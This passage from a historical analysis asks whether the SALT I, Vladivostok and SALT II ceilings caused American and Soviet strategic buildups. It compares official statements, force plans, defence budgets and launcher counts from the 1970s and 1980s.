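Critics in 1979 could point to earlier promises about SALT I. That year, the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* compared what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972 with what followed. Laird had said that SALT I applied the brakes to Soviet missile deployments. General Royal Allison, a member of the U.S. delegation, had guessed that the Soviet Union would not put MIRVs on all its large SS-9 missiles. But in 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying four new types of ICBM, three of them with MIRVs.

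The 1972 forecasts were plainly wrong, and the Carter administration was making very similar ones. But SALT I had not limited MIRVs at all, so its failure to slow them is stronger evidence that officials are too optimistic when they promote a treaty than that a limit of 1,320 would fail.

Other critics disputed the forecast of what the Soviet Union would do without SALT II. John Lehman, later Reagan's navy secretary, argued that Soviet spending was already so high that the country could not afford more than the treaty allowed. He thought the main difference without the treaty would be that the Soviet Union kept 200 to 300 old missiles. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that the 250 or so systems the Soviet Union would have to scrap were primitive missiles and decrepit bombers from the 1950s, and that the new Backfire, which the ceiling did not count, could replace the bombers. If Luttwak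 was right, the reduction would have lowered the number of Soviet weapons but barely weakened Soviet forces.

The Pentagon's private view in 1976 was closer to the critics' than Ford's public statements were. According to Rumsfeld's paper, even the best possible agreement would not prevent "a major build-up" in Soviet forces over ten years or greatly reduce American spending, though it might slow Soviet growth somewhat late in that period. The benefits would be "modest", and failure to agree would not be disastrous. The paper argued that some of the options under consideration were worse than no agreement, which gave the Pentagon a reason to play down the consequences of failure. It still called equality at very high levels a valuable precedent for later cuts.

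Ford had also weakened his own case. At the press conference, another reporter asked whether he meant to stay below the ceiling or try to reach it. Ford said that he would stay below it, but that "we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling", and that his budget would aim at that objective. The aide-mémoire set only maximums and contained no such obligation. Twelve days later, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger not to circulate the transcripts of Ford's and Schlesinger's press conferences because they contained inaccuracies. They did not specify which statements were inaccurate, so it is unclear whether they meant this one.

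The argument that caps lead to cuts is still hard to judge. Nitze expected the opposite, and asked what anyone could hope for from SALT III after such a precedent. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 did bring large cuts, using units and counting methods that drew a good deal on SALT. Cuts therefore followed caps, as Kissinger had predicted. However, American Foreign Relations credits the reductions largely to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then ending the Cold War. The caps may have made the cuts easier to write into a treaty without making either government want them.

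### Agreements that recorded existing plans

Some observers thought from the start that the accord would do very little. On 9 December 1974 the trade magazine Aviation Week (1974) said in an editorial that the accord let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated" in modernizing their forces. The same issue carried a report that the United States would press ahead with the MX.

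Officials came close to agreeing that the ceilings changed little, at least for American forces. Kissinger wrote that the administration had set the MIRV limit to match a "minimum program" it already considered necessary. In their fact sheet, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt found essentially no constraint on planned American delivery vehicles, although they put the MIRV limit about 10 per cent below programmed totals.

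Political scientists later turned this observation into a general argument about treaties. By the 1990s scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with international agreements, even when nobody punishes violations. SALT seemed to fit this pattern, as a 1988 study directed by Gloria Duffy examined the Reagan administration's many charges of Soviet cheating on arms agreements and dismissed all but one as inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant.

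Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that compliance with an undemanding treaty proves little. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, not realizing that the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to join, and they tend to avoid those they would be tempted to break.

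Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying as a treaty deepens. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each can sustain a cut of 5 per cent by threatening only two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate for ever can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. The exact numbers are specific to this example, but the pattern suggests that rivals without a strong means of enforcement will usually settle for shallow terms.

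By this standard, Downs and colleagues found little depth in either SALT agreement. The Interim Agreement's freeze on ICBM launchers exempted those the Soviet Union was already building, and the United States was building none. SALT II cut total delivery vehicles but allowed MIRVed ICBMs to grow by 40 per cent. With cruise missiles on bombers included, total weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues quoted the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the programmes both sides had projected.

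The 40 per cent roughly matches the declarations of June 1979, when the two countries had 1,158 MIRVed ICBMs between them and the treaty allowed 1,640. But that comparison uses the forces of 1979 as its baseline. The Carter administration estimated that without a treaty the Soviet Union could have more than 1,100 MIRVed ICBMs by 1985, and the treaty's limit of 820 for each side was about a quarter below that. Downs and colleagues accepted that a treaty's depth should ideally be measured against what would have happened without it, and they called their own substitute measures crude. Their argument explains very well why compliance with SALT is weak evidence of restraint, but it gives less support to the claim that there was no restraint.

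*Superpower Arms Control* (1987), a Harvard study edited by Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass, used the history of past agreements to test common claims about arms control. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the work. One of the claims was that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence. According to a notice in Foreign Affairs, the cases suggested "quite the contrary".

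That finding counts against one harm that defence-minded critics commonly feared from SALT. It only partly supports the idea that the agreements changed little. If spending tended to rise after agreements, it may have done so because presidents offered new weapons to win support, as Moynihan and Scoville believed, or because it was going to rise anyway. The finding also seems to conflict with Gaddis's observation that Congress delayed strategic programmes after SALT I, though both could be right if Congress delayed particular weapons while budgets eventually recovered.

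### What the critics could say to this

Critics have a good answer to the claim that the ceilings merely recorded existing plans. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, planners in both countries had known the figures of 2,400 and 1,320 for more than four years. The compatibility that Goldblat noticed could mean that negotiators had fitted the limits to the programmes, or that planners had since adjusted their programmes to the limits. Critics argue the second, so the match in 1979 isn't evidence against them.

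Plans also tend to shrink. In 1972 Laird told the Senate that three programmes were necessary under SALT I, but the Heritage Foundation pointed out that only Trident was still viable by 1977. A ceiling that matches a government's plans may therefore be well above what it would have built. The same example also weakens the critics' case, because the B-1 was cancelled even though SALT I permitted it.

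The best evidence that an agreement could help a programme comes from Rumsfeld's paper. The Pentagon thought that if cruise missiles were left for a later negotiation, Congress might stop supporting the long-range cruise missile, because SALT II would not have "legitimized" it as an agreed part of the strategic balance. Pentagon officials evidently believed that including a weapon in the treaty would help it get money. This is a prediction about one programme, and they may have been wrong about Congress, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that agreements only record plans without affecting them.

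### Blame and credit

If the ceilings changed little, they deserve neither the critics' blame for the buildup nor the defenders' credit for restraint. Yet both sides argued that the ceilings mattered and also that they changed little. In April 1979 Brown told the Council on Foreign Relations that SALT II could save as much as $30 billion over ten years. In the same speech he said that the United States could develop and deploy each of its planned weapons on schedule, and would need to expand its strategic effort.

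Brown's two claims are consistent if the treaty restrained the Soviet Union without changing American plans. The administration more or less believed this, but it doesn't explain why Soviet leaders would sign. The strategist Colin Gray thought they would accept only terms that hardly affected their programmes, or severe terms that were still better than the alternatives. Fear of American rearmament could have led them to accept severe terms, but an American official's confidence that he had got the better of the bargain isn't evidence that it did.

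The worst-case argument can also combine the two claims, because under it a ceiling could match Soviet plans and still reduce American purchases. But the fact sheet described the savings as avoided increases *above* programmed levels. On this account, the accord prevented further increases that the United States had not yet decided on, but cut little from the buildup it had already planned.

The critics were similarly inconsistent. Lehman could not consistently hold that SALT II permitted only what the Soviet Union would do anyway and also blame the treaty for the Soviet buildup. The Heritage Foundation was more careful when it accused the Soviet Union of using SALT I to legitimize a buildup already under way. On that account, the agreement did not start the buildup, so the harm would have to lie in a weaker American response. Carnesale and Haass looked for this lulling effect and did not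 find it.

Doty's position is more coherent than most because it accounts for timing. The ceilings would have no effect until forces reached them. How soon Soviet MIRVed missiles would reach their limit of 1,320 depended on how fast the Soviet Union deployed them. At the 120 a year that Sloss considered, they would have reached the limit only as the accord expired, so the limit would never have constrained deployment. At 200 a year, they would have reached it in mid-1981, and the limit would have prevented about 880 missiles by the end of 1985.

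In 1976 the Pentagon forecast that, without an agreement, the Soviet Union would have 1,700 to 2,300 MIRVed missiles by 1985, which implied adding 155 to 210 a year. The Soviet Union declared 752 launchers in June 1979, an average of about 165 a year. At that rate it would have reached the Vladivostok limit of 1,320 in late 1982, leaving about three years in which the limit could have held its force down.

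## Did officials plan up to the ceilings?

Officials can use a ceiling as an argument for a programme they already wanted or as a planning target that sets the programme's size, and the two uses look much the same in a transcript. Suppose a navy plans to build ten submarines and a new treaty allows twelve. The admirals may tell the legislature that the treaty makes it essential to pay for all ten, which is the first use, or they may raise the plan to twelve, which is the second. The first use can still add weapons if the legislature would otherwise have paid for only eight, but it can't take the navy beyond ten.

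American officials clearly used the Vladivostok ceilings as an argument, starting within days of the summit. There is much less evidence that they used the ceilings to set the size of any programme, and the plans and budgets of the time mostly suggest they did not.

### The meeting and press conference of 2 December 1974

The National Security Council met on 2 December, eight days after the summit ended. In notes for the meeting, Kissinger (1974, *National Security Council Meeting*) already listed the critics' complaints, including that the total of 2,400 provided for an American buildup and that the MIRV limit would force a massive one.

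According to the minutes filed with those notes, Kissinger argued, as he would again that week, that "overkill" existed at any level. Schlesinger asked him to keep that argument out of public debate because it would not help get the defence budget through Congress. Ford then said that, with a cap in place, "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". Kissinger replied that if Congress refused, it would be "buying perceived inferiority", and that the administration could still make all its earlier arguments for the defence programme.

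Ford's remark, which out of context reads like an instruction to build to 2,400, came straight after Schlesinger expressed worry about the budget. An arms agreement might persuade legislators that they could spend less, and Ford and Kissinger wanted to use it as an argument for spending instead. Kissinger's reference to the earlier arguments suggests that he and Ford had in mind a programme that predated the accord.

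Kissinger also had a diplomatic reason for spending. He said Soviet leaders could hold up the treaty if they came to believe that the United States had no chance of meeting its permitted levels. He therefore opposed any cut within the executive branch and wanted "at least Jim's budget", meaning Schlesinger's. This is the most direct argument by an official in the minutes that the ceilings created a need for money. However, Schlesinger had already requested the sum that Kissinger wanted to protect.

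One exchange does sound like a plan to use the headroom. Kissinger said that the United States had "200 extra launchers we can play with" and could "go heavier on Trident" if it wanted to. Schlesinger answered, "We shall." But the limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles would have made this difficult, because Trident missiles carried MIRVs and the Pentagon already planned to have more MIRVed missiles than that. Extra Tridents would have had to displace other MIRVed missiles, so the room for extra launchers was useful mainly for bombers and single-warhead missiles.

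That evening Ford twice told reporters that the United States had an obligation to keep its forces up to the limits. He had said nearly the same thing that morning, so this was probably a considered position. Yet in the White House transcript he also denied that the accord permitted "an agreed build-up", and he claimed that it made some reductions below existing programmes. He expected strategic spending, which he agreed was about $18 billion a year, to stay level apart from inflation, even with the new B-1 bomber and Trident submarine. When a reporter asked how many years this would continue, Ford said it would last until the two sides could negotiate reductions below 2,400 and 1,320.

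Ford's last answer partly supports the critics, because he was treating the ceilings as a reason to maintain the current level of spending. But a level budget is hard to reconcile with a plan to add hundreds of launchers.

A few days later General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a military electronics association that the accord was only a first step towards mutual reductions. Until then, he said, the United States must ensure "the adequacy of our strategic arsenal" within the agreed limits. The Press' *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974), a Reuters report, described this as favouring a buildup. That may be right, but Brown named no weapons and no numbers. He also said that neither country would be able to disarm the other with a first strike in the foreseeable future, which did little to support urgent expansion. He could have given this speech whether he wanted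 to build up to the ceiling or only to protect his existing budget.

### American plans compared with the limits

The plans are better evidence than the speeches. In October 1974, a month before the summit, Kissinger told Ford that the American programme consisted of 1,000 ICBMs, 496 Poseidon missiles, 240 Trident missiles and 240 B-1 bombers, or 1,976 delivery vehicles in all. According to the OSD Historical Office, he thought reaching even 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons and buying newer ones, which he considered expensive and unnecessary.

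The Pentagon's five-year plan projected 1,450 MIRVed missiles by fiscal 1983 (600 Minuteman III, 154 MX, 480 Poseidon and 216 Trident), according to the memorandum that Lodal and Sonnenfeldt sent Kissinger on 14 December with their draft fact sheet. That was 130 more than the limit of 1,320. The Pentagon would have had to cut its plan by 9 per cent, which Lodal and Sonnenfeldt rounded to 10.

The table lists these plans beside the agreed limits, along with two narrower limits that the United States offered at Vladivostok and Brezhnev preferred to leave out.

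| Category | American plan | Limit | Plan compared with limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All delivery vehicles | 1,976 | 2,400 | 424 below |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,450 | 1,320 | 130 above |
| New heavy bombers | 240 | 250 (offered) | 10 below |
| Missiles on new submarines | 240 | 288 (offered) | 48 below |

Ford spoke of keeping forces up to the agreed level. For MIRVed missiles, that therefore meant building fewer than the Pentagon planned. Under the limit on all delivery vehicles, which he had also accepted, it would have meant adding 424 to the number Kissinger had counted, and neither man proposed any weapon to make up the difference.

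The MIRV figures also complicate Sloss's conclusion that the limit of 1,320 appeared designed to fit American plans. He had counted 1,286 planned missiles. The five-year plan had 50 more Minuteman IIIs than his total and 154 MX missiles that he left out, but 16 fewer Poseidons and 24 fewer Tridents, a net difference of 164. Sloss was right if the MX was still only a possibility, but if it was a firm programme, the limit required a modest cut. In 1974 the MX was years from production, and a cut in planned missiles is easier to accept than a cut in existing ones.

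The ceiling of 2,400 was less demanding. The White House put existing American forces at about 2,300 delivery vehicles, and Kissinger's programme would add 480 new Tridents and B-1s. If the United States retired nothing, it would have 2,780, and the accord would require it to give up 380, which matches the fact sheet's "several hundred". To reach Kissinger's total of 1,976, it would have to retire about 800. On these figures, its own plans called for about twice as many retirements as the accord did.

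The plans also influenced the limits. According to Kissinger's notes, the United States could not have accepted a much lower MIRV limit without endangering the Trident programme, and the proposed limits on new bombers and submarine missiles were "more than adequate" for completing the B-1 and Trident programmes. In both cases American negotiators began with what the armed services intended to build and looked for a limit that would allow it.

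The total of 2,400 came about differently. In October the United States had proposed 2,200 for each side. The Soviet Union wanted 2,400 for itself and 2,200 for the United States, partly to compensate for British missile submarines. In talks that month, Brezhnev was willing to grant the Americans 2,400 in 1985 only if they agreed not to use the last 200. Ford insisted on equality and so ended up with a right to 200 more launchers than his government had asked for. He seems to have valued the extra 200 as a symbol of equality, with no particular weapons in mind for them.

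The Pentagon had almost certainly drawn up these plans before the summit, so they show what it wanted before the ceilings existed but not how it responded to them. To see its response, one has to look at the budgets.

### The budgets for 1976 and 1977

Ford was about to settle the budget for fiscal 1976, the first after Vladivostok, and he brought it up at the meeting of 2 December. Schlesinger wanted $94.6 billion in outlays, while the Office of Management and Budget wanted about $93 billion. Ford said he would consider the substance of the request and also "this question of perceptions related to the agreement". He was evidently open to giving the Pentagon more because of how a smaller budget might look so soon after the accord.

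The amount at stake was less than 2 per cent of the total, and Schlesinger attributed the difference to inflation. He said he could manage on $94.6 billion without reducing any programmes. Both figures covered all American forces, and by Ford's estimate strategic weapons took only about a fifth of the money. So the accord may have helped Schlesinger defend his request, but nobody in this exchange suggested starting or enlarging a strategic programme because the limits allowed it.

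Lodal and Sonnenfeldt called the accord's effect on the budget an extremely complex subject. Ford and Schlesinger had both indicated that the accord would probably not raise strategic spending in constant dollars. For the public fact sheet, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt preferred a claim they thought less open to argument, that the accord would not make the United States spend more than it already planned to. They also wrote that the accord "requires no additional programs". The fact sheet was meant to win support, so one would expect it to be reassuring, but the private covering memorandum contains no plan to fill the ceilings either.

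The fiscal 1977 budget is a better test because planners had had a year to adjust. In January 1976 the administration proposed to end production of the Minuteman III, the only American ICBM still being made, after fiscal 1976. It had deployed 550, compared with the 600 planned in December 1974. It also postponed production of the Mk-12A, a more powerful warhead for the same missile. Even without more Minuteman IIIs, the Tridents still to come would have brought the United States close to the limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles. The administration therefore seems to have been trimming its plans to fit under the limit rather than looking for ways to fill it.

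The administration partly reversed itself three months later. It asked Congress for another $317 million, including $260.7 million to buy 60 more Minuteman IIIs with their spares and $56.3 million to start producing the new warhead. This is the clearest case of an enlarged missile programme in the two years after Vladivostok. The record of the 30 April 1976 hearing, in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1977* (1976), explains why it happened.

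George Mahon, the chairman, asked what had changed in the previous two months. Lieutenant General Alton Slay of the Air Force answered that the SALT negotiations had slowed down tremendously. The administration no longer expected an agreement by the summer that would make additional missiles unnecessary. Slay added in his written statement that the Soviet Union was going ahead with four advanced ICBMs and two new submarine missiles.

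The Air Force could have had 700 Minuteman IIIs by the middle of 1979, each replacing an older single-warhead missile in an existing silo. Together with the 480 Poseidons and 216 Tridents of the 1974 plan, that would have made 1,396 MIRVed missiles, 76 over the Vladivostok limit even without the MX. The United States could have stayed within the limit with 700 Minuteman IIIs only by giving up other missiles, so a force of that size was an option for a world with no treaty. The administration asked for more missiles because the prospect of a ceiling was fading, which is close to the reverse of what the critics alleged.

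An agreement would not necessarily have saved the money. Slay told the committee that if the two sides reached one, the Air Force would ask to spend the funds on modernizing its older Minuteman IIs. According to the budget papers, keeping the production line open would give the United States flexibility in the negotiations, which is close to the bargaining-chip reasoning that Scoville and Schelling criticized. A critic could reasonably count spending on such hedges as a cost of negotiating, even when the hedges have nothing to do with the height of the ceiling.

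Congress was more willing to pay for weapons than Kissinger had feared in 1972, when he doubted that it would fund a buildup to the Soviet level. In March 1976, Mahon's committee suggested that the Minuteman line might need more money. It had already approved a transfer of about $40 million to keep the line going, and Mahon said that many members were pleased to receive the new request. The House also added a Trident submarine to the administration's budget request that year, but it was trying to expand the navy generally, so the addition doesn't show on its own that the House wanted to use the room under the ceiling.

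### The MX and the spending promises of 1979

The Pentagon wanted the MX missile years before anyone needed to win votes for SALT II, and before Brezhnev and Carter had agreed on any limit for MIRVed ICBMs. The five-year plan of 1974 already included 154 of the missiles. Carter approved full-scale development in June 1979, days before he signed the treaty. The timing made the missile look like a concession to win votes for SALT II, as the Federation of American Scientists had suspected since early that year.

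The treaty's limits also did not determine how many MX missiles the United States planned to buy. Carter's plan, announced in September 1979, was for 200. If the United States also kept its 550 Minuteman IIIs, it would have 750 MIRVed ICBMs, 70 fewer than the 820 SALT II allowed. The 1974 plan had called for 754, made up of 600 Minuteman IIIs and 154 MX missiles. The planned total barely changed over five years of negotiation, though planners could easily have adopted the limit as a target.

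The treaty could have affected whether and when Carter approved the MX missile. He had cancelled the B-1 in 1977, so he was willing to refuse a weapon that the armed services wanted. If he would have delayed or cancelled the MX without SALT II, then the politics of the treaty added as many as 200 missiles to the force he planned, even though no planner set out to fill the ceiling of 820. This is the most plausible case that the treaty licensed an American buildup, but it depends on a judgement about Carter's intentions that can't be settled from the force plans.

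Several senators, including Sam Nunn of Georgia, made clear in 1979 that their votes on SALT II depended on a larger defence budget. On 12 December, Carter announced a five-year programme to raise defence spending by more than 4.5 per cent a year after inflation, well above the 3 per cent goal NATO governments had already adopted.

Carter's promise was a rate of growth for the whole defence budget, which nobody can derive from a limit of 2,250 launchers, and most of the money would go to forces that SALT did not cover. The senators wanted compensation for a treaty they distrusted, and a lower limit might not have made them ask for less. By December Carter also had other reasons to promise more, since Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran a month earlier. The treaty probably contributed to the increase, but the height of its ceilings had very little effect.

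### Soviet decisions around 1970

The Soviet Union published no defence plans that outsiders could compare with the limits. The best evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry. These papers became available long after the Cold War. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used them and the histories of the Soviet design bureaus to reconstruct the missile programme of the 1970s.

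Podvig found that Soviet leaders made the main choices in the late 1960s and early 1970s, during a dispute so bitter that participants called it the "small civil war". The dispute was over whether to keep relying on vulnerable missiles, which were useful mainly for striking first, or to build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. The leaders chose missiles with several warheads in hardened silos. Work on the SS-18 began in 1969 and on the SS-17 and SS-19 in 1970, before the Interim Agreement of 1972 and several years before Vladivostok.

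Soviet leaders chose three missiles instead of one largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to hold down the cost of converting silos. Podvig thinks this cost was probably the main limit on how many missiles they deployed. He thinks the size of the ICBM programme depended on such internal factors and not necessarily on arms control.

The planners of that period wanted 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and intended to hold that level for the rest of the decade. SALT II later allowed the Soviet Union 820 MIRVed ICBMs, including 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each. If the other 512 were SS-19s with six warheads each, the total would be 3,080 + 3,072 = 6,152 warheads. Several hundred single-warhead missiles would bring it into the planned range or slightly above. The treaty would thus have let the Soviet Union carry out almost exactly the plan it had made about a decade earlier.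 The match may be partly a coincidence, but the ceiling can't have been the source of a plan that came before it.

A ceiling could still have protected the plan from later cuts, as critics argued in the American case. But a ceiling can do this only where someone has the power to cut the programme and its defenders must persuade them not to. Podvig concludes that the main causes of the Soviet buildup were the inertia of the military industry and the lack of any means of containing it. If so, Soviet missile builders had little need of a treaty to defend their budgets.

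Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders did feel pressure to limit military spending. Kissinger told the National Security Council that for Brezhnev "every weapon comes out of somebody's pocket". In August 1975 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that the Politburo wanted to seek significant reductions in military spending at the next Party Congress, and that American cruise missiles were an obstacle. Dobrynin wanted those missiles limited, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But if Soviet leaders did feel this pressure, an agreed right to 1,320 MIRVed missiles may have been more useful to their armed forces than Podvig's account suggests.

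Soviet officers valued rights they had no plans to use. At Vladivostok the United States proposed a limit of about 200 on heavy missiles with MIRVs. According to Kissinger, the Soviet side said it planned no more than that, but its generals would not give up the right to have more. A government that insists on a high limit may therefore not intend to reach it.

Soviet planners also dropped weapons that the ceiling would have allowed. In the mid-1970s they planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s, mobile single-warhead missiles, by 1985. Kissinger knew roughly what they intended and told his colleagues that these missiles would now have to come out of the Soviet total. But the Soviet Union found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed during the SALT II talks to eliminate it.

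Podvig's evidence is strongest on which missiles the Soviet Union built and weaker on how many, and there is little of it on submarines. One Soviet decision could still have been a response to Vladivostok. In 1976 the Soviet Union began work on improved versions of all three of its new ICBMs, and the improved SS-18 carried ten warheads, while most earlier ones had carried eight. Because the accord limited missiles and not warheads, adding warheads was a sensible way to get more out of a fixed number of launchers. But Podvig found that the main purpose of the improvements was accuracy, which Soviet designers would have wanted with or without a ceiling.

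## Did the counted forces rise to the limits?

Some of the counted forces rose nearly to their limits. At the end of 1985 the United States had 1,198 MIRVed missiles under SALT II's limit of 1,200, and the Soviet Union had 818 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs under a limit of 820. But the American total of launchers and bombers shrank in the decade after Vladivostok and never reached the accord's limit of 2,400 by any count. The Soviet total was above that limit from the start.

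### The counts

When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, each government handed over a list of its forces by category. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) published the lists among the treaty documents, together with figures the two governments had agreed for November 1978. Both sets are official counts under the treaty's rules. For other years, the most consistent source is the year-end totals in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, which Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1987) compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They relied on US government documents for both countries because the Soviet Union published almost nothing about its own forces.

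The table also uses Podvig's archival figures for Soviet ICBMs and estimates for the end of 1986 by Norris, Cochran and colleagues, from *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter in the 1987 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The American MIRV figures for 1974 are inferred from warhead totals. For example, the United States had 656 submarine missiles with 3,824 warheads. If each Poseidon carried ten warheads and each older Polaris counted as one, 352 of the missiles must have been Poseidons.

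| What is counted | Limit | US 1974 | US 1979 | US 1986 | USSR 1974 | USSR 1979 | USSR 1986 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delivery vehicles, as declared in June 1979 | 2,400, then 2,250 | – | 2,283 | – | – | 2,504 | – |
| Delivery vehicles, year-end series | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,106 | 2,086 | 1,957 | 2,423 | 2,548 | 2,506 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 (1,320 at Vladivostok) | 802 | 1,046 | 1,190 | 10 | 752 | 1,154 |
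| MIRVed missiles plus cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | 802 | 1,049 | 1,321 | 10 | 752 | 1,194 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 450 | 550 | 550 | 10 | 608 | 818 |

The two Soviet totals for 1979 differ by only 44. Most of the difference is probably old missiles on diesel submarines, which the treaty left out. The American totals differ by 197, for a more important reason.

### The American total and the bombers in storage

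In June 1979 the United States declared 573 heavy bombers. The year-end series lists 376 bombers, but 60 of those were FB-111As, medium bombers that fell outside the treaty's definition of a heavy bomber. That leaves 316 B-52s in operational units, so the other 257 declared bombers were elsewhere, mostly in storage in the Arizona desert. SALT II applied to weapons "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed" until their owner dismantled or destroyed them.

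The operational count of US delivery vehicles fell from 2,106 in 1974 to 1,905 in 1983, and was 1,957 in 1986. The highest figure in the series, which begins in 1946, is 2,268 for 1967. The highest recorded total under the treaty's count was 2,284, in the agreed figures for November 1978, compared with the limit of 2,400.

A treaty count for later years has to be estimated. If the United States had scrapped none of the 573 bombers by the end of 1986 and had added its first 18 B-1Bs, its bombers and 1,645 missile launchers would have totaled 2,236 delivery vehicles. Even counting a few dozen retired Titan missile silos that might still have been awaiting demolition, the total would have been more than 100 below 2,400.

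This is poor evidence that an equal ceiling creates a duty to match it. The pressure to match should have been strongest on the total, because Jackson's amendment was about that number and it was the easiest for voters to understand. Yet the Soviet lead in the year-end series grew from 317 in 1974 to 549 in 1986 under Ford, Carter and Reagan, even though Reagan was spending heavily on new strategic weapons. If any of them had wanted to close the gap quickly, he could have tried returning to service some of the stored bombers, which already counted toward the ceiling. Instead, the number of operational B-52s fell.

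The stored bombers may partly explain why there was less pressure to build up to the limit. Counting them, the United States was at 2,283, close enough to 2,400 for a president to claim rough equality without buying anything. In that case, the United States met the political demand for equal numbers with aircraft it had already retired.

### A Soviet total that stayed where it was

The Soviet Union declared 2,504 delivery vehicles in 1979 and still had about 2,500 in the mid-1980s. SALT II would have required it to cut to 2,250, but the treaty was never ratified, so the Soviet Union was never obliged to make the cut. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (1985) nevertheless criticized it for being at least 250 over that limit.

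But the total stopped growing because the Soviet Union retired old launchers as it added new ones. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* (1986) reports an aide to Senator Dale Bumpers as saying that the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to stay within the treaty, compared with 48 for the United States. Podvig's table lists 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers for every year from 1980 to 1990 except 1985, when there were 1,397.

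The same table shows that in the early 1980s, 100 of these launchers held SS-11 missiles with no warheads. By 1985, 99 new mobile SS-25s had replaced them. (American analysts counted fewer SS-25s, 72 as late as October 1986.) Since the Soviet Union could add a mobile missile only by giving up an older launcher, it probably kept the unarmed missiles to trade in. If so, the ceiling gave it a reason to keep obsolete weapons, but this was far from a buildup.

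Soviet submarine missiles did fill an older limit exactly. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 950 submarine launch tubes, the most that the Interim Agreement of 1972 allowed it. The United States declared 656, the number it had started with, although it could have gone to 710. The state of each country's shipbuilding explains this difference better than anything in the agreement, which gave both countries room to build. The United States was between submarine programmes at the time, and its first Trident submarine didn't deploy until October 1982.

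### 818 launchers under a limit of 820

The clearest case of a filled limit under SALT II is the one on MIRVed ICBMs. For 1985, Podvig's table lists these Soviet launchers of MIRVed types:

- 278 for the SS-18, the heavy missile, with ten warheads each
- 30 for SS-18s with one very large warhead each
- 360 for the improved SS-19, with six warheads
- 140 for the improved SS-17, with four warheads
- 10 more of the SS-17 type, six of which held missiles for Perimeter, a backup system for sending launch orders

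They add up to 818, two below the limit. The American estimate in the 1987 SIPRI chapter is identical: 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s.

At least 36 of the 818 launchers did not hold a MIRVed missile. They still counted because SALT II classed launchers by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one warhead. Every launcher of a type developed for such missiles also counted, except those used for tests and training. The negotiators chose this rule because satellites can't see how many warheads a missile in a silo carries. At two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for MIRVed and older missiles looked alike, so all ICBM launchers there counted as MIRVed.

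The rule made the limit somewhat tighter than it looks, because the 30 single-warhead SS-18s counted toward the limit of 820. The Soviet Union could have given each of them ten warheads without using any more of its allowance, but it still had 30 with single warheads in 1990. If the Soviet government had wanted everything the limit allowed, it would presumably have converted them.

To tell whether the limit drew the Soviet force up to 820 or negotiators set it to fit the force, we need to know what the Soviet Union was already committed to when it signed. Podvig separately tabulates silos by hardness, their ability to withstand a nearby explosion. The Soviet Union had to rebuild its silos before they could take the new missiles, and it hardened them in the process. In 1979 it had 818 silos hardened to at least 30 atmospheres. Of these, 758 were for missiles of MIRVed types, and 60 were for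 a version of the SS-11 whose warheads could not be aimed separately. In 1985 it again had 818 silos in this group, all for MIRVed types.

In June 1979 the Soviet Union had declared only 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, so much of the remaining conversion was probably under way when Brezhnev signed. On this evidence the limit of 820 was a round number just above a nearly finished construction programme whose outline Soviet leaders had settled years earlier. The negotiators had discussed the figure for some time before the signing, so Soviet planners may have added a few silos to reach it, but the limit is unlikely to have produced the several hundred others.

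The same figures could also mean that the limit stopped the programme from going further, since the number of hardened silos did not grow after 1979. Launcher counts from after the United States abandoned the treaty in November 1986 make this less likely. Podvig's table lists 811 launchers of MIRVed types in 1987, 810 in 1988, 788 in 1989 and 744 in 1990. Political restraint may explain part of this, because the Soviet government had said that it would keep to SALT II "for the time being". But if the limit alone had been holding the force down, the force would probably have grown at least a little once the American withdrawal gave Soviet leaders an excuse.

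The Soviet Union did not reach the wider MIRV limits. At the end of 1986 it had 1,154 MIRVed missiles on land and at sea, 46 below SALT II's limit and 166 below the 1,320 agreed at Vladivostok. It had added about 400 since mid-1979, or 54 a year, a third of the average rate up to 1979. Deployment slowed well short of 1,320, so the Vladivostok MIRV limit never directly constrained it.

### Kissinger's bet on heavy missiles

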